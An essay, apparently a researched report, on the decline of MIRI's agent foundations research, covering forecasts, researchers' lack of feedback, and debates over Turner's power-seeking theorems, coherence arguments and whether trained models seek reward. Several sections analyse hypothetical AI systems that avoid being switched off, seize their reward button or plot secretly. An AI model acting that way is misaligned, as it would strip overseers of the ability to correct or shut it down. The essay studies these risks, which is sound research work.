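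Serial work is also hard to speed up with more copies of the same AI. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, examines this problem for research in general. If research can be divided freely among automated researchers, they could cause an explosion of technological growth. Limits on dividing the work would slow the explosion, and strict enough limits would prevent it. AI could also speed up serial work if each system became more intelligent or developed good research judgment much faster than people do. In a field that depends on a few insights in the right order, that would help far more than a million assistants of ordinary ability. It would also bring the danger closer, because a system with that much judgment is close to the kind of AI the theory is supposed to make safe.

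### What a pause would be for

MIRI's new policy seems to undercut its old reason for closing the team. If governments halted AI development for ten years, theorists would have the time they had lacked. In the illustration, if a ten-year pause starts at once and the research continues throughout, the programme faces only five years of risk. Its chance of finishing first rises from 31% to 68% with a nine-year median timeline, and from 7% to 42% with a four-year one.

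After MIRI announced the closure, a reader argued that a pause is useful because people use the time for something, and asked why MIRI would not sponsor research on problems that somebody must eventually solve. Even if the plan was to wait for a more intelligent generation, the reader added, that generation would presumably want as much earlier work as possible. Another reader suggested maximising the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which people gain insights into alignment, since a long delay achieves little if almost nobody is doing the research.

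Someone at MIRI replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, including projects that would be valuable only if there were a pause. Its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the person replying considered the research good for the world. Timelines cannot explain this answer, since a project that looks hopeless only because AGI is near should look much better assuming a long halt. Soares and Yudkowsky must also have doubted either the theory or the ability of people today to find it, and their preference for human enhancement suggests that the second doubt mattered a great deal.

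An institute with limited staff could reasonably concentrate on the political work of securing a pause and leave the mathematics to others, since a pause has to happen before anyone can use it. In 2024 MIRI judged its efforts to bring one about very unlikely to succeed, though still better than any other plan it knew of. It did largely shift to political work. For its 2025 fundraiser, a member of MIRI listed the technical governance team's work and a book as the results of recent donations, whereas earlier donations had paid for alignment papers. The choice still had a drawback, because theoretical skills take years to build and a scattered team is hard to reassemble when a pause begins.

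### Where the forecasts stand

Forecasts have moved in both directions since the closure. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Broad timelines* that "long" timelines used to mean more than thirty years and now mean ten to twenty, while "short" now means two to five. One reader of the essay gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five.

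Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, has moved his forecast later. In the comments on Ord's essay, a co-author of the scenario said that Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing and 2028 before they finished. Ord later attributes to him a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives by January 2029, when the current US presidential term ends, and a further 35% chance that it arrives in the following term. His median is therefore around 2031, close to the date implied by MIRI's poll, which was nine years from late 2023. The two forecasts come from different people and use different definitions, but they show how a researcher can lose time even when the expected date hardly moves. A researcher who expected to have nine years of work left in late 2023 would expect about five in late 2026.

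The wide spread of these forecasts matters as much as their medians. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, yet he gives a 24% chance that transformative AI comes after January 2037. For superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, his 10th and 90th percentiles are 2027 and 2195. A constant yearly chance of arrival with a five-year median would put 90% of the probability within 17 years. The illustration above may therefore be too pessimistic about slow research, which has a substantial chance of having decades under his forecast.

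Demski and Benson-Tilsen show that a researcher's forecast can be a poor guide to their choice of work. Demski gave rapidly self-improving general AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2029, according to Benson-Tilsen, yet he planned to continue his research on agents. Benson-Tilsen, who left the field, argues that the evidence does not support such confidence. In his view, a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas that evolution found through a very long search and people have not yet found. He cited language models' weakness on new and creative tasks as evidence, though their progress in mathematics has since weakened that part of his case. Demski replied that AI companies had already changed their training methods twice when an older method ran into limits. He also argued that AI needed only the human abilities that speed up AI research, because the others could follow.

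Demski acknowledged that his forecast depended on whom he had last talked to. He would put superintelligence decades away after talking with Benson-Tilsen or Sam Eisenstat, but less than ten years away after talking with Kokotajlo. More recently, he had leaned towards the shorter view. A forecast this unstable is a poor reason to abandon ten years of specialised training, but he could not ignore the shorter estimates either.

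Given this uncertainty, Ord recommends planning for the whole range of dates. His example is a book that has a one-in-five chance of appearing too late but still keeps 80% of its expected value. He also thinks people working on AI risk already concentrate heavily on early arrival, which leaves slower projects neglected. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen similarly says people should also work on what would help if AGI comes in 20 or 50 years.

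The reader with the five-year median for automated AI research agreed with much of the essay but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. The reader argued that early arrival is more dangerous, and that it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. Work done for an early date also tends to remain useful if AI comes late, the reader argued, while work done for a late date is less often useful if AI comes early. That last claim is doubtful for agent foundations. Theorists may learn from experiments on today's models which ideas deserve attention, but they will not learn from those experiments alone how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. If AGI takes thirty years, somebody will still have to do that work, and it will go faster if a few people have kept at it.

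## Why did the lack of feedback drive people out?

People keep working on a slow theory only if they can tell whether they are making progress. For that they need a feedback loop, a way to learn quickly whether their work is correct and whether it matters to the goal. Mathematics is very good for checking whether work is correct, but it cannot show whether the work matters.

A theorem about agents usually has the form "every agent that meets condition A will do B". A proof shows that B follows from A, but not whether any real AI system will meet condition A. Anyone who knows some logic can check the five-and-ten argument line by line and still not know whether a real AI will ever choose its actions by searching for proofs about itself. Similarly, Turner's theorems on power-seeking hold for agents that always choose optimally, and nobody has shown that training produces such agents. A theorist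 can therefore prove correct theorems for years without finding out whether they apply to real AI systems.

Of the people who publicly explained their moves, only Kwa gave poor feedback as his main reason. Demski also complained about it, but he blamed secrecy and kept working on the same problem. So the evidence that poor feedback drove people out comes mostly from one person, though his account is unusually detailed.

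### Kwa's year at MIRI

In the dialogue that Bird Concept and colleagues published, Kwa describes joining MIRI as a long shot. Vivek Hebbar had impressed him, and he hoped that Hebbar's work with Nate Soares might have an unusually large impact. He thought that everyone else might be studying cognition in the wrong way and that a small team could do it properly. He also thought Soares might know of dangers that others had overlooked, although he later found that the Alignment Research Center was already thinking about them.

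The team began by asking how existing alignment proposals would fail, usually because of the sharp left turn, and whether anyone could fix them. It then tried to learn how Soares saw the problem. Peter Barnett took Soares's view to be that researchers have to understand cognition itself to see how a proposal fails, so the team moved on to idealised agents. Barnett says Soares later seemed to think this had been the goal all along, but Barnett remembers it differently.

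The team usually dropped a problem after a few days to a few months, when they found that it was intractable or not what they wanted. Two recurring difficulties ruled out a number of proposals. First, an agent that reasons about its own thinking may rebuild its concepts, or invent a moral philosophy that changes its priorities. Second, as an agent learns, the concepts somebody used to state its goal may stop meaning what that person intended.

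Kwa felt that the team learned very little from the directions it dropped. A line of research was useless unless it was both tractable and relevant. A failed experiment at least produces a measurement that may help with the next attempt, but working out the wrong definition may produce nothing similar.

Kwa, frustrated, once asked Soares which projects outside the main direction he would approve of, and they came up with two. One was to build a system with readable internal workings that could solve Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The other was to understand how neural networks transfer a style from one work to another. Kwa worked on them on and off for several months and made little headway. When he returned for advice, he learned that Soares had never been very excited about either. Soares remembers telling him at the start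 that he did not see how such projects would help, but that Kwa should go ahead if he felt he had something to learn. He was trying to teach Kwa to follow his own curiosity. He added that he would have been running experiments on a small language model himself if he had seen a way to solve alignment through them.

Kwa called the result a "severe lack of feedback loops". He attributed it to a shortage of concrete problems and the lack of a clear account of how the work would make AI safer. He thought the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual research method and the difficulty of communicating with him were probably to blame. A better-run project could have avoided much of this.

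Soares's meetings with the team were long but infrequent. He gave the team about 20 hours in each of his mentoring weeks, which averaged more than three hours a week over the six-week cycle and was generous by the standards of most doctoral supervision. But if the team started on a wrong approach just after he left, it could spend five weeks on it. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, which Soares said would be a greater burden on him. Barnett thought the team often lost months on work that Soares considered unpromising, and Jeremy Gillen estimated that poor communication roughly halved the project's speed. Kwa also says that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had a mistaken approach, so the team learned to disagree with him less.

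Secrecy cut off other sources of correction. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas even from the team, because he thought they were close to insights that would make AI more capable. He thought that good researchers could manage without them, and that the chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing. Late in the project, the team discussed its work with an alignment researcher outside MIRI, who pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. Nothing about theoretical research had prevented the team from having this conversation months before. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for easy discoveries to remain.

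Inexperience made the work harder. Kwa thinks people learning a skill should choose problems on which they succeed at least half the time, and his team succeeded much less often than that. He had wanted someone to give him well-defined computer science problems, though he recognised that this didn't fit a project whose purpose was deconfusion.

Even with weekly meetings, open discussion and experienced staff, Kwa's team would probably still have struggled to get past deconfusion. Soares's method starts with two conflicting intuitions, that something is possible and that it is impossible. The researcher then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict disappears. Kwa had heard that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group in Berkeley, did something similar when they studied how a machine could infer people's preferences from their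 behaviour. They had proofs that behaviour alone cannot determine preferences, yet in practice an onlooker can often guess them well. That group moved on fairly quickly to ordinary computer science and experiments. Kwa's team never did, and he guessed that the other group's problem was simpler.

Kwa felt capable of working through a conflict between intuitions, but he never learned how to find one. In one exercise, the team considered a driver who passes a cliff on the way to work and doesn't swerve. The driver feels that they could have swerved, but in a deterministic universe they could not have. To Kwa this looked like a confusion about the word "could". He later explained that anyone who settles the matter by separating two meanings of the word loses the chance of a deeper insight, because holding on to both intuitions for long enough can lead to a new decision theory. No proof or experiment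 shows in advance which confusions are worth that effort. Hebbar, who was more comfortable with open-ended problems, observed that someone may have enough of a feel for an informal problem to work on it but be unable to pass that feel on to others. In that case colleagues can't supply the missing feedback either.

### How a theory can correct itself

Gillen had a better experience with the same method. He wanted the simplest possible model of an agent that could improve its beliefs about the world without changing what its goal meant. In Solomonoff induction, the theory of prediction behind AIXI, every hypothesis about the world is completely separate, so a goal defined in one may mean nothing in another. Gillen instead used a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities that describe how they depend on one another. Different models can share variables in a Bayes net, so the agent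 can replace one part of its model with a more detailed version without changing the variable its goal refers to. Gillen says this works only some of the time.

Barnett then noticed that the agent did not seem able to plan to gather evidence. An invented example shows what can go wrong. A prize worth 10 is in one of two boxes, with equal probability, and the agent may open only one. Before choosing, it can pay 1 to look through a window that shows where the prize is. Without looking, it wins on average

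0.5 × 10 = 5

and if it looks first it is sure to win, so it gets

10 − 1 = 9

But if the agent judges looking by what it believes now, it still expects to pick the right box only half the time. It therefore gives looking a value of 5 − 1 = 4 and never looks. To arrive at 9, it has to predict that it will know more after looking and will choose differently as a result.

The agent therefore needed a model of its own future planning. The team proposed a fix, worked through small cases, found a new fault and tried again. Gillen says potential problems usually felt minor until he wrote out a tiny, fully specified version and tried to fix it. In doing this, he unintentionally arrived at the reasons for MIRI's older research on Vingean reflection and logical uncertainty.

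Nobody had to run anything on a computer, though most versions of the agent were small enough to program. The feedback went beyond checking proofs, since the team tested a definition of an agent against something that any capable agent should be able to do. Gillen ran into MIRI's old problems by accident, which is some evidence that the institute had not chosen them arbitrarily. The evidence would be stronger if his team had not been trying to absorb MIRI's way of thinking. Gillen says the exercise produced no insights that were new to other people and left many faults unrepaired. An agent on paper could also pass every such test and still have little in common with the systems that companies build.

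### The case of DNA

By the end of the project, Kwa suspected that alignment research needed more data rather than more insight into the data it already had. He cited a story he had heard from David Bau, an interpretability researcher, about biology in the 1940s and 1950s, when many people were trying to work out the basic mysteries of life from first principles. The mathematician John von Neumann designed a pattern in a grid of simple cells that could build other patterns, including copies of itself. He also reasoned that heredity must use a digital code, because such a code makes it possible to correct errors. But he got no further, and Francis Crick, Rosalind Franklin and James Watson explained far more using X-ray crystallography, which reveals a molecule's structure from the way it scatters X-rays.

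Kwa thought theoretical biologists had not come close to designing a bacterium whose descendants could survive only on cellulose. He expected theory to help just as little in designing an AI agent that would only ever want to make diamonds.

A reader with a neuroscience degree objected that the story left out Erwin Schrödinger. In *What Is Life?* (1944), Schrödinger argued that genetic material must be stable, like a crystal, but cannot just repeat one pattern, because then it could carry little information. He concluded that it must be an "aperiodic crystal", a stable structure in which a few basic units vary in their order. Another commenter pointed out that "crystal" was a loose term, because DNA does not crystallise inside a cell. But Watson and Crick both credited Schrödinger with guiding their search. Many biologists at the time expected the hereditary molecule to be a protein, so without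 his idea the search might have taken much longer.

Kwa accepted the correction and added a note to the dialogue directing readers to it. He also gave up his claim that physicists could easily have discovered relativity with modern data, such as the drift of clocks on satellites. The reader had replied that new concepts are much harder to find than they look in hindsight. Kwa then learned that Hendrik Lorentz had worked out the key equations of special relativity between 1892 and 1904 without finding the theory behind them, which Einstein did in 1905.

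Kwa and the reader continued to disagree about how much researchers can learn from data without theory. Neuroscientists had told Kwa that a scanner able to measure individual neurons would help their field more than a theoretical breakthrough. Interpretability researchers already have the equivalent, because they can read every number in a neural network. The reader answered that neuroscientists have collected ever finer data for a hundred years and still understand very little, because without a theory they don't know which facts to collect. When the reader tried to find out whether all parts of the human cortex run the same algorithm, the enormous literature on the cortex's structure was almost no help, because nobody knows how that structure relates to the cortex's function.

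In his reply, Kwa suggested that a young science gains most from clearer concepts and a mature one from experiments and engineering. He thought AI fits neither description. People are still confused about what an agent is, which suggests the science is young, yet machine learning is a huge field that has advanced mainly through engineering. He added that even if engineering is enough to build AGI, aligning it will still require theory, and said he did not know what to conclude.

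The corrected history supports pure experiment less strongly than Kwa's first version did, but it also gives little support to theory without data. Schrödinger's idea narrowed the search, but his reasoning alone would not have revealed the double helix. Others found it within ten years using X-ray images.

### Neither mathematics nor science

Alex Altair does not think his field has to wait for new observations. In *Agent foundations*, he argues that ordinary scientists observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it, while he and his colleagues already know the underlying laws, including the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms work. They want to know what those laws lead to, such as how many possible AI systems would end up seeking power whatever their final goals. On this view, the answers already follow from what people know, just as the truth of a conjecture follows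 from the axioms. This approach would fail in chemistry, because everyday observation leaves open too many theories of matter, but Altair believes that decades of living among agents have given him enough data about agency.

Altair thinks that whether people can do this work depends partly on when they live. Archimedes had human beings as examples of general-purpose computers, but Altair doubts that he could have discovered the theory of computation, because nothing in his life would have suggested a computing machine. Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's day, a century before electronic computers, could have discovered it if they had thought the future depended on it.

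In a conversation about chaos theory, Altair described two standards for deciding whether researchers have solved a problem. Scientists have to predict reality successfully, while mathematicians do not exactly try to predict anything and can make do with methods they generally agree work. Agent foundations has trouble with feedback largely because its researchers want results that are true of real agents, but until they have a theory to test, they can only judge their work as mathematicians do.

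A reader outside the field objected to the essay at length, arguing that people need experiments to find out whether a mathematical framework corresponds to anything real. The reader added that people remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the great majority that did not. The theory of computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition, and nobody yet knows whether agency is another. The reader also asked why a theory of agents should apply to the first dangerous AI if it does not apply to human beings or existing AI systems.

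Altair replied that by "experiments" he had meant running code on neural networks, which he saw no use in at his present stage, and not every kind of contact with reality. When he formulated a conjecture, he worried constantly about whether its assumptions matched the world, and he intended to apply his theory once he had one. He had been working for a little over three years and would not be surprised if he needed a few more.

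This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it also supports Kwa's point, because a researcher who follows the method may work for six or seven years without a clear sign that the definitions are right. Altair's examples from physics do not show that people can safely do without such signs. He mentions cosmologists, who cannot experiment on the universe, but they can observe it with telescopes. He also mentions the physicists who got the first nuclear reactions mostly right at the first attempt, but Enrico Fermi's group tested many smaller piles of uranium and graphite before starting the first reactor in 1942.

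Another reader compared agent foundations to string theory, whose subject matter physicists cannot yet study by experiment. Altair answered that he wants a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the reader asked to see one. A mathematically trained commenter offered an example. Solomonoff induction had led him to predict that language models would be fairly good at continuing sequences produced by randomly chosen programs, without special training. Experiments apparently confirm this. Other research suggests that training on such sequences also improves a model's predictions of ordinary text. The commenter called the connection very loose, and it concerns how a system learns, not what goals it has. Still, theorists can evidently get this kind of feedback from existing models if they look for it.

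### What present systems can show about later ones

Some researchers consider that kind of feedback almost worthless for alignment. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a LessWrong essay from December 2023, argues that the classic worries about AI came from thinking about human beings, who plan, deceive and fight over small differences in values. An AI would be dangerous if it could do the same with greater intelligence. On this view, if language models show no sign of secret plotting, that means they are not yet the kind of system people feared, not that the fears were mistaken.

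On this view, language models are safe for the same reason that they are limited, and AI companies are working hard to remove the limits. An engineer who has rightly concluded that today's models are safe might make one small change to their design, see better results, and not notice that the conclusion no longer holds.

In the comments, one critic agreed that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots says little about more powerful systems, but thought the essay claimed far too much. Researchers can build models with dangerous tendencies and study them under controlled conditions, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease. The critic also saw about a 15% chance that AI will be able to automate research while still doing all its serious planning in written language that people can read. If so, methods for monitoring today's models could carry over almost directly. The author admitted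 that the title may have been inaccurate, but maintained that nobody has good grounds to assume AGI will share the limitations of current systems.

Another critic asked how much dangerous goal-seeking an AI needs to reach a given level of ability. People can direct useful language models fairly easily, although these models could have turned out to be as wilful as chimpanzees, which do a task mainly when they want the reward. The critic treated this as modest evidence, between 1.5 to 1 and 2 to 1, that AI could greatly speed up science without dangerous goals of its own. Evidence of that strength would raise a 50% probability to between 60% and 67%. The critic wanted researchers to keep revising their estimates, and to give new evidence more weight as AI systems come closer to AGI.

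The author answered with a story about a tribe that adopts a stray puppy from a nearby technological civilisation. When the puppy grows up loyal, the tribe concludes that the civilisation means no harm, although its dictator is already ordering the region cleared. The critic replied that language models, unlike puppies, can do impressive intellectual work and remain steerable. The evidence of 2023 favoured the critic. Weak evidence can still be useful, and "nearly no data" would be right only if no important property carried over from one generation of AI to the next.

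The essay is also somewhat less persuasive now than when it was written. Its author expected language models to stay safe even at a thousand times their size, but only under the training methods then in use, and companies had changed those methods by 2025. By the essay's own reasoning, systems that are better at planning and pursuing goals are closer to the kind people fear, so experiments on them should be more informative than experiments on the chatbots of 2023.

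Some questions can't be tested yet, because no superintelligence exists to experiment on, and an advanced AI might invent a new kind of AI that works quite differently from today's. But theorists may still be able to learn from current systems which kinds of mind are likely to come first, and study those instead of every possible agent. Similarly, the problem of self-reflection seemed hopeless to Kwa in full generality, but he thought experiments might one day reveal what form reflection takes in real systems, and so justify assumptions that would make the theory manageable.

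Quick feedback is also risky, because it can draw people towards whatever is easy to measure. Raemon worried that researchers would find alignment theory hopeless and turn to machine learning projects that mostly make AI more capable. Kwa replied that the value of such projects depends on how hard alignment is. Research that quickly advances both safety and capability may solve alignment before AGI arrives if the problem is fairly easy, but if it is very hard, the research brings AGI closer while alignment is still unsolved. Neither a proof nor a benchmark score can show researchers how hard alignment is. Kwa thought it reasonable to try a different angle when a problem is too hard, since the simplifying assumptions that would make it solvable may depend on later advances in theory or on knowing how AGI will work.

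## Did deep learning make models of ideal agents look irrelevant?

MIRI's researchers studied agents in general because nobody in 2014 knew what kind of AI would come first. By the end of 2022, the likely answer was large neural networks trained on text. These were the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and they looked little like the perfect decision makers in the theory. Alex Turner, who had proved theorems about such decision makers, came to think that the theory had misled him about trained networks. Jeremy Gillen instead decided that he had relied too heavily on language models as a guide to future AI.

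### Why theorists start with a utility function

Theorists often model a capable agent as maximising expected utility. One of their main reasons is the coherence argument, that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can end up giving away something it values for nothing.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap any option for one it likes better. It starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a dollar, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers B for C and a dollar, and finally A for B and a dollar:

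A → C → B → A, at a cost of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3

The agent has its original option back and is three dollars poorer, and the trader can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

The pump works because the preferences are circular. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls preferences coherent if they are complete (for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z). If an agent's preferences over a finite list of outcomes are coherent, a utility function U can represent them, with U(x) greater than U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y.

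At this stage the numbers only put the outcomes in order, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe the same preferences. To cover gambles as well, von Neumann and Morgenstern needed further conditions. The most disputed is independence, which says that if an agent prefers A to B, it must also prefer a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same result in both cases. Together with a technical condition that rules out infinitely good or bad outcomes, these conditions imply that the agent chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility.

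The argument has a gap, as Turner himself has pointed out, because it doesn't limit what the agent may care about. The victim of the money pump might enjoy trading, or want to own C at noon and B at one o'clock. If utility can depend on the entire history of the world, any behaviour maximises some utility function, so we can't predict anything by assuming that the agent is coherent. The argument is informative only if we also assume something about the agent's goals, for example that it cares about money and not about the order of its trades.

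Even an agent with simple, coherent goals need not be dangerous. It could avoid every money pump and want only to finish today's crossword and then stop. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* raises the possibility that coherence arguments favour a kind of goal-directedness that would not threaten people.

### What Turner proved

Turner's theorems were meant to apply to nearly all goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a numerical reward in each. A policy tells the agent what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

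In one of Turner's examples, an agent can end up in one of three final states: eating candy, eating chocolate or hugging a friend. It can go straight to the candy and stay there, or it can wait and then choose between the chocolate and the hug. Suppose that each final state has a random reward between 0 and 1, and that the agent cares mostly about the distant future. If candy has the highest reward, swapping its reward with chocolate's produces one goal for which waiting is best, and swapping it with the hug's produces another. Waiting is therefore optimal for two thirds of goals.

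Waiting also gives the agent more power, which the paper defines as the reward an agent can get, averaged over many goals. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of n averages n/(n + 1). An agent stuck with the candy gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that has waited can choose the better of two rewards and gets 2/3.

This worried people because the same argument applies if the candy is replaced with being switched off. If staying on leaves 99 other final states within reach, and the rewards are random in the same way, being switched off is optimal for only one goal in a hundred. The general proof works by finding a copy of the smaller set of options inside the larger one. It doesn't assume a human-like desire for power, which answers critics who thought the whole worry came from treating machines as people.

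Turner and colleagues said they expected later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to the ones that real systems learn. But even for optimal policies, the theorems are far from showing danger. In the candy example, waiting counts as seeking power, yet it takes nothing from anybody. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines a range of such theorems, including Turner's. The argument for catastrophe needs agents with many different goals to seek enough power to disempower humanity, and Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, contends that the theorems do not establish this. An agent may prefer to keep some options open without seeking nearly that much power.

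### What training actually does

A language model begins as a network full of random numbers. Developers show it enormous amounts of text and have it assign a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. Its error at each step is

loss = −log P(next fragment | text so far)

The loss is about 2.3 if the network gave the correct fragment a probability of 10%, and about 0.7 if it gave 50%. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to reduce this loss, and the process repeats over trillions of fragments.

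The result can continue almost any text, but it doesn't yet behave like an assistant. Developers next train it on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and some procedure scores them. Many of the methods go back to a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992. In its simplest form, the change to the network's numbers θ is proportional to

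R × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s, and R is the reward. The second factor, a gradient, is the direction in which to change the numbers to make that action more likely. A high reward makes the step larger and a negative reward reverses it.

Neither stage gives the model a utility function, which would assign a value to each outcome, or a table of beliefs with probabilities to consult when it acts. The model does output probabilities, but they are probabilities of the next fragment of text, not beliefs about the world. The reward is absent after training, when only its effects on the network remain. A network may still develop something that works like beliefs and goals, because that helps it do well in training. The loss and the reward rule don't show whether the finished network has done so.

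### Turner's change of view

Turner had doubts before he left theory. In 2021 he told AXRP that maximising an objective seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for the kind of AI people would want. Earlier still, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo had told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was a mistake. Turner replied that physicists learn how cows roll downhill by starting with a spherical cow and then adding the details that matter. He argued that if most goals favour avoiding shutdown and even people can see this, a very capable agent will probably see it too, even if the agent isn't optimal. He said he could not predict how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was sure Kasparov wouldn't let him force checkmate in two moves.

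Ngo answered that some simplified models leave people with a worse understanding than they had before. The best possible policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computing power. In Ngo's view, it is closer to a cheat sheet with an entry for every situation than to a skill, and the two look alike only in very simple cases. He knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft but could still say useful things about AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that played it well. He also suggested that training might be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing ones that plan towards outcomes. In that case, agents trained on almost any reward might do well without learning to seek power.

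Turner disagreed at the time, but he later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right and that ignoring him had made Turner's own work much less useful.

Turner's second paper, accepted for a leading machine learning conference in 2022, answered part of Ngo's complaint by replacing the assumption of optimality with a much weaker one. Its results cover agents that choose better actions only somewhat more often than worse ones, agents that settle for a good enough result, and even agents that reliably choose the worst. They require only a decision procedure that can be redirected at many different targets by changing a setting, such as its utility function. If more of the possible targets require the agent to stay on, most settings produce an agent that stays on. Turner thought this paper had some chance of applying to real training. But by the time he announced it, he was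 much more excited about shard theory and hesitated to share a result that might encourage people to think in terms of utility maximisation.

His deeper objection, made in 2022, was that people had confused the signal that trains a system with the goal of the system that results. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot has probably not been thinking about the button at that stage, so the presses don't strengthen a desire for it. If a robot that cares about tidying later realises that seizing the button would change its motives, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because it might no longer tidy afterwards.

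Some theorems guarantee that certain learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest reward, however the system starts out. Turner replied that these theorems generally require the system to keep trying every action in every state. A person who learned this way would have to try every drug, and a robot would soon destroy itself. He also rejected the argument that selecting systems for high reward must produce systems that want reward. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet people want food, friends and children, and seldom want copies of their genes for their own sake. If the rewarded object is always the only red thing in the room, training selects for reaching red things just as strongly as for getting reward.

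Together, these points make the case against idealised agents hard to dismiss. The theorems assume an agent with a fixed goal and derive what follows. Training, however, starts with random numbers and adjusts them locally, and the resulting system's goals depend on its examples, its design and the order in which it learned things. A theorist who treats the reward as the agent's utility function skips over how training forms goals, which is the step where alignment succeeds or fails. More theorems about maximisers wouldn't explain that step, and they could draw attention to the wrong dangers.

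Critics replied that Turner's argument suits some systems better than others. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, combines a trained network with a search through possible moves. One critic argued that with enough search, the program reaches real wins and losses and corrects the network's mistakes. Such programs will sacrifice pieces or territory when they are ahead to secure the win, because their reward depends only on whether they win. To the critic, this showed that the system was pursuing its reward. Turner answered that what the network has already learned mostly guides the program's choices, so the program as a whole doesn't directly optimise the reward. The disagreement depends on how much of a system's ability comes from planning at the moment of action, which Turner himself had called probably the key factor.

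A machine learning researcher who joined the debate agreed that people in alignment had often confused optimising a system for a score with making it optimal for that score or giving it the score as a goal. But the researcher also warned against the opposite mistake of concluding that training can never produce a planner because it consists of many small adjustments. Some academics had reasoned similarly when they inferred from next-word prediction that language models could only parrot.

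Turner has since revised part of his argument. He had assumed that systems start reinforcement learning with no concept of reward. But a language model has already been trained on text about reward, including many stories about AI systems that want it, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. By 2025 he considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, though he still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it spontaneously. His claim about motives is now less certain, but the revision doesn't restore the older view, because whether a model seeks reward still depends on its training history.

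### Why the theory might apply anyway

Defenders of agent foundations can accept the whole account of training, because MIRI's bet was about capable agents in general, however engineers built them. They can argue that companies that want systems able to reach difficult goals in unfamiliar circumstances will keep changing their methods until they get them, and that the theory will apply to those systems even if it didn't apply to the chatbots of 2022.

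Gillen used to think that language models were basically simulators, which imitate the people who write text and have no goals of their own. He thought reinforcement learning was the dangerous part, so a safe strategy was to use little of it and build very capable assistants from something close to a pure language model. He said this in a public talk to people learning about alignment. He later decided that he had absorbed a fashionable idea and had tried too hard to adjust his views to the best technology of the moment.

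Gillen still thought that a system without goals can't have the wrong goals, but he decided he had been wrong to assume that a system could do research beyond human ability without having goals. Such a system will meet obstacles that nobody has met before, so it can't get past them by copying. It must have some model of how its actions lead to results, and choose actions because of those results. Gillen calls this goal-directedness. He also stopped treating the amount of reinforcement learning as a measure of danger, because any two systems that can do the same difficult research must both reason this way, however their developers trained them.

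The simulator idea also had a weakness. Another commenter imagined training text in which a scrambled code comes before the password it was made from. The writer started with the password, and scrambling it is easy. A model reading from left to right has to recover the password from the code, which can be much harder, so good prediction may require abilities the writer never used. A sceptic replied that the model would fail if the code were strong, and asked what experiment had led anyone to prefer one picture to the other. Varying the code's strength would be one way to compare them, but neither side reported doing so.

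The most important objection to Gillen was that high ability seems to require only that a system can pursue many goals, taking up a different one in each context. A system that pursues one fixed goal everywhere is much more obviously dangerous. Gillen granted most of this but considered a system that switches goals unstable. A person who drops everything at the sight of ice cream does worse at everything else and will try to change. Someone who ignores free money on Tuesdays will regret it on Wednesdays. Research takes a long time, so a capable researcher needs at least some long-term goals, and those give it a reason to combine or remove its other goals.

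He admitted that the strength of this pressure varies and that he didn't know how hard such inconsistencies are to remove. Another critic of the coherence argument observed that people who want more influence usually earn money, take courses and make powerful friends. People who want to become more consistent do quite different things, such as taking long walks to think about what they have really wanted over the years. This gives some reason to doubt that competence depends heavily on coherence, since ambitious people would presumably then spend more time trying to become consistent.

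A second group of critics thought that the superhuman case might not matter, because AI systems at roughly human level might first do a great deal of alignment research that people could use to prepare for superhuman ones. Gillen expected that a system general enough to do this research would already have goals that nobody had precisely specified, and would be hard to direct at a task as vague as solving alignment. He said he might change his mind if models stayed at the level of a human researcher for more than two years.

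*Foom & Doom 2* takes the defence further by arguing that future AI will be of a different type from today's and, unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough, will pursue its goals ruthlessly, without regard for whether people live or die. It mainly argues against researchers who focus on language models and put the probability of doom at about 50% or less, which it considers far too optimistic. If it is right, even a good description of present networks would not describe the type of AI that researchers need to understand. But since nobody can examine that future type, the argument needs independent reasons to expect it, and the coherence argument alone does not supply them.

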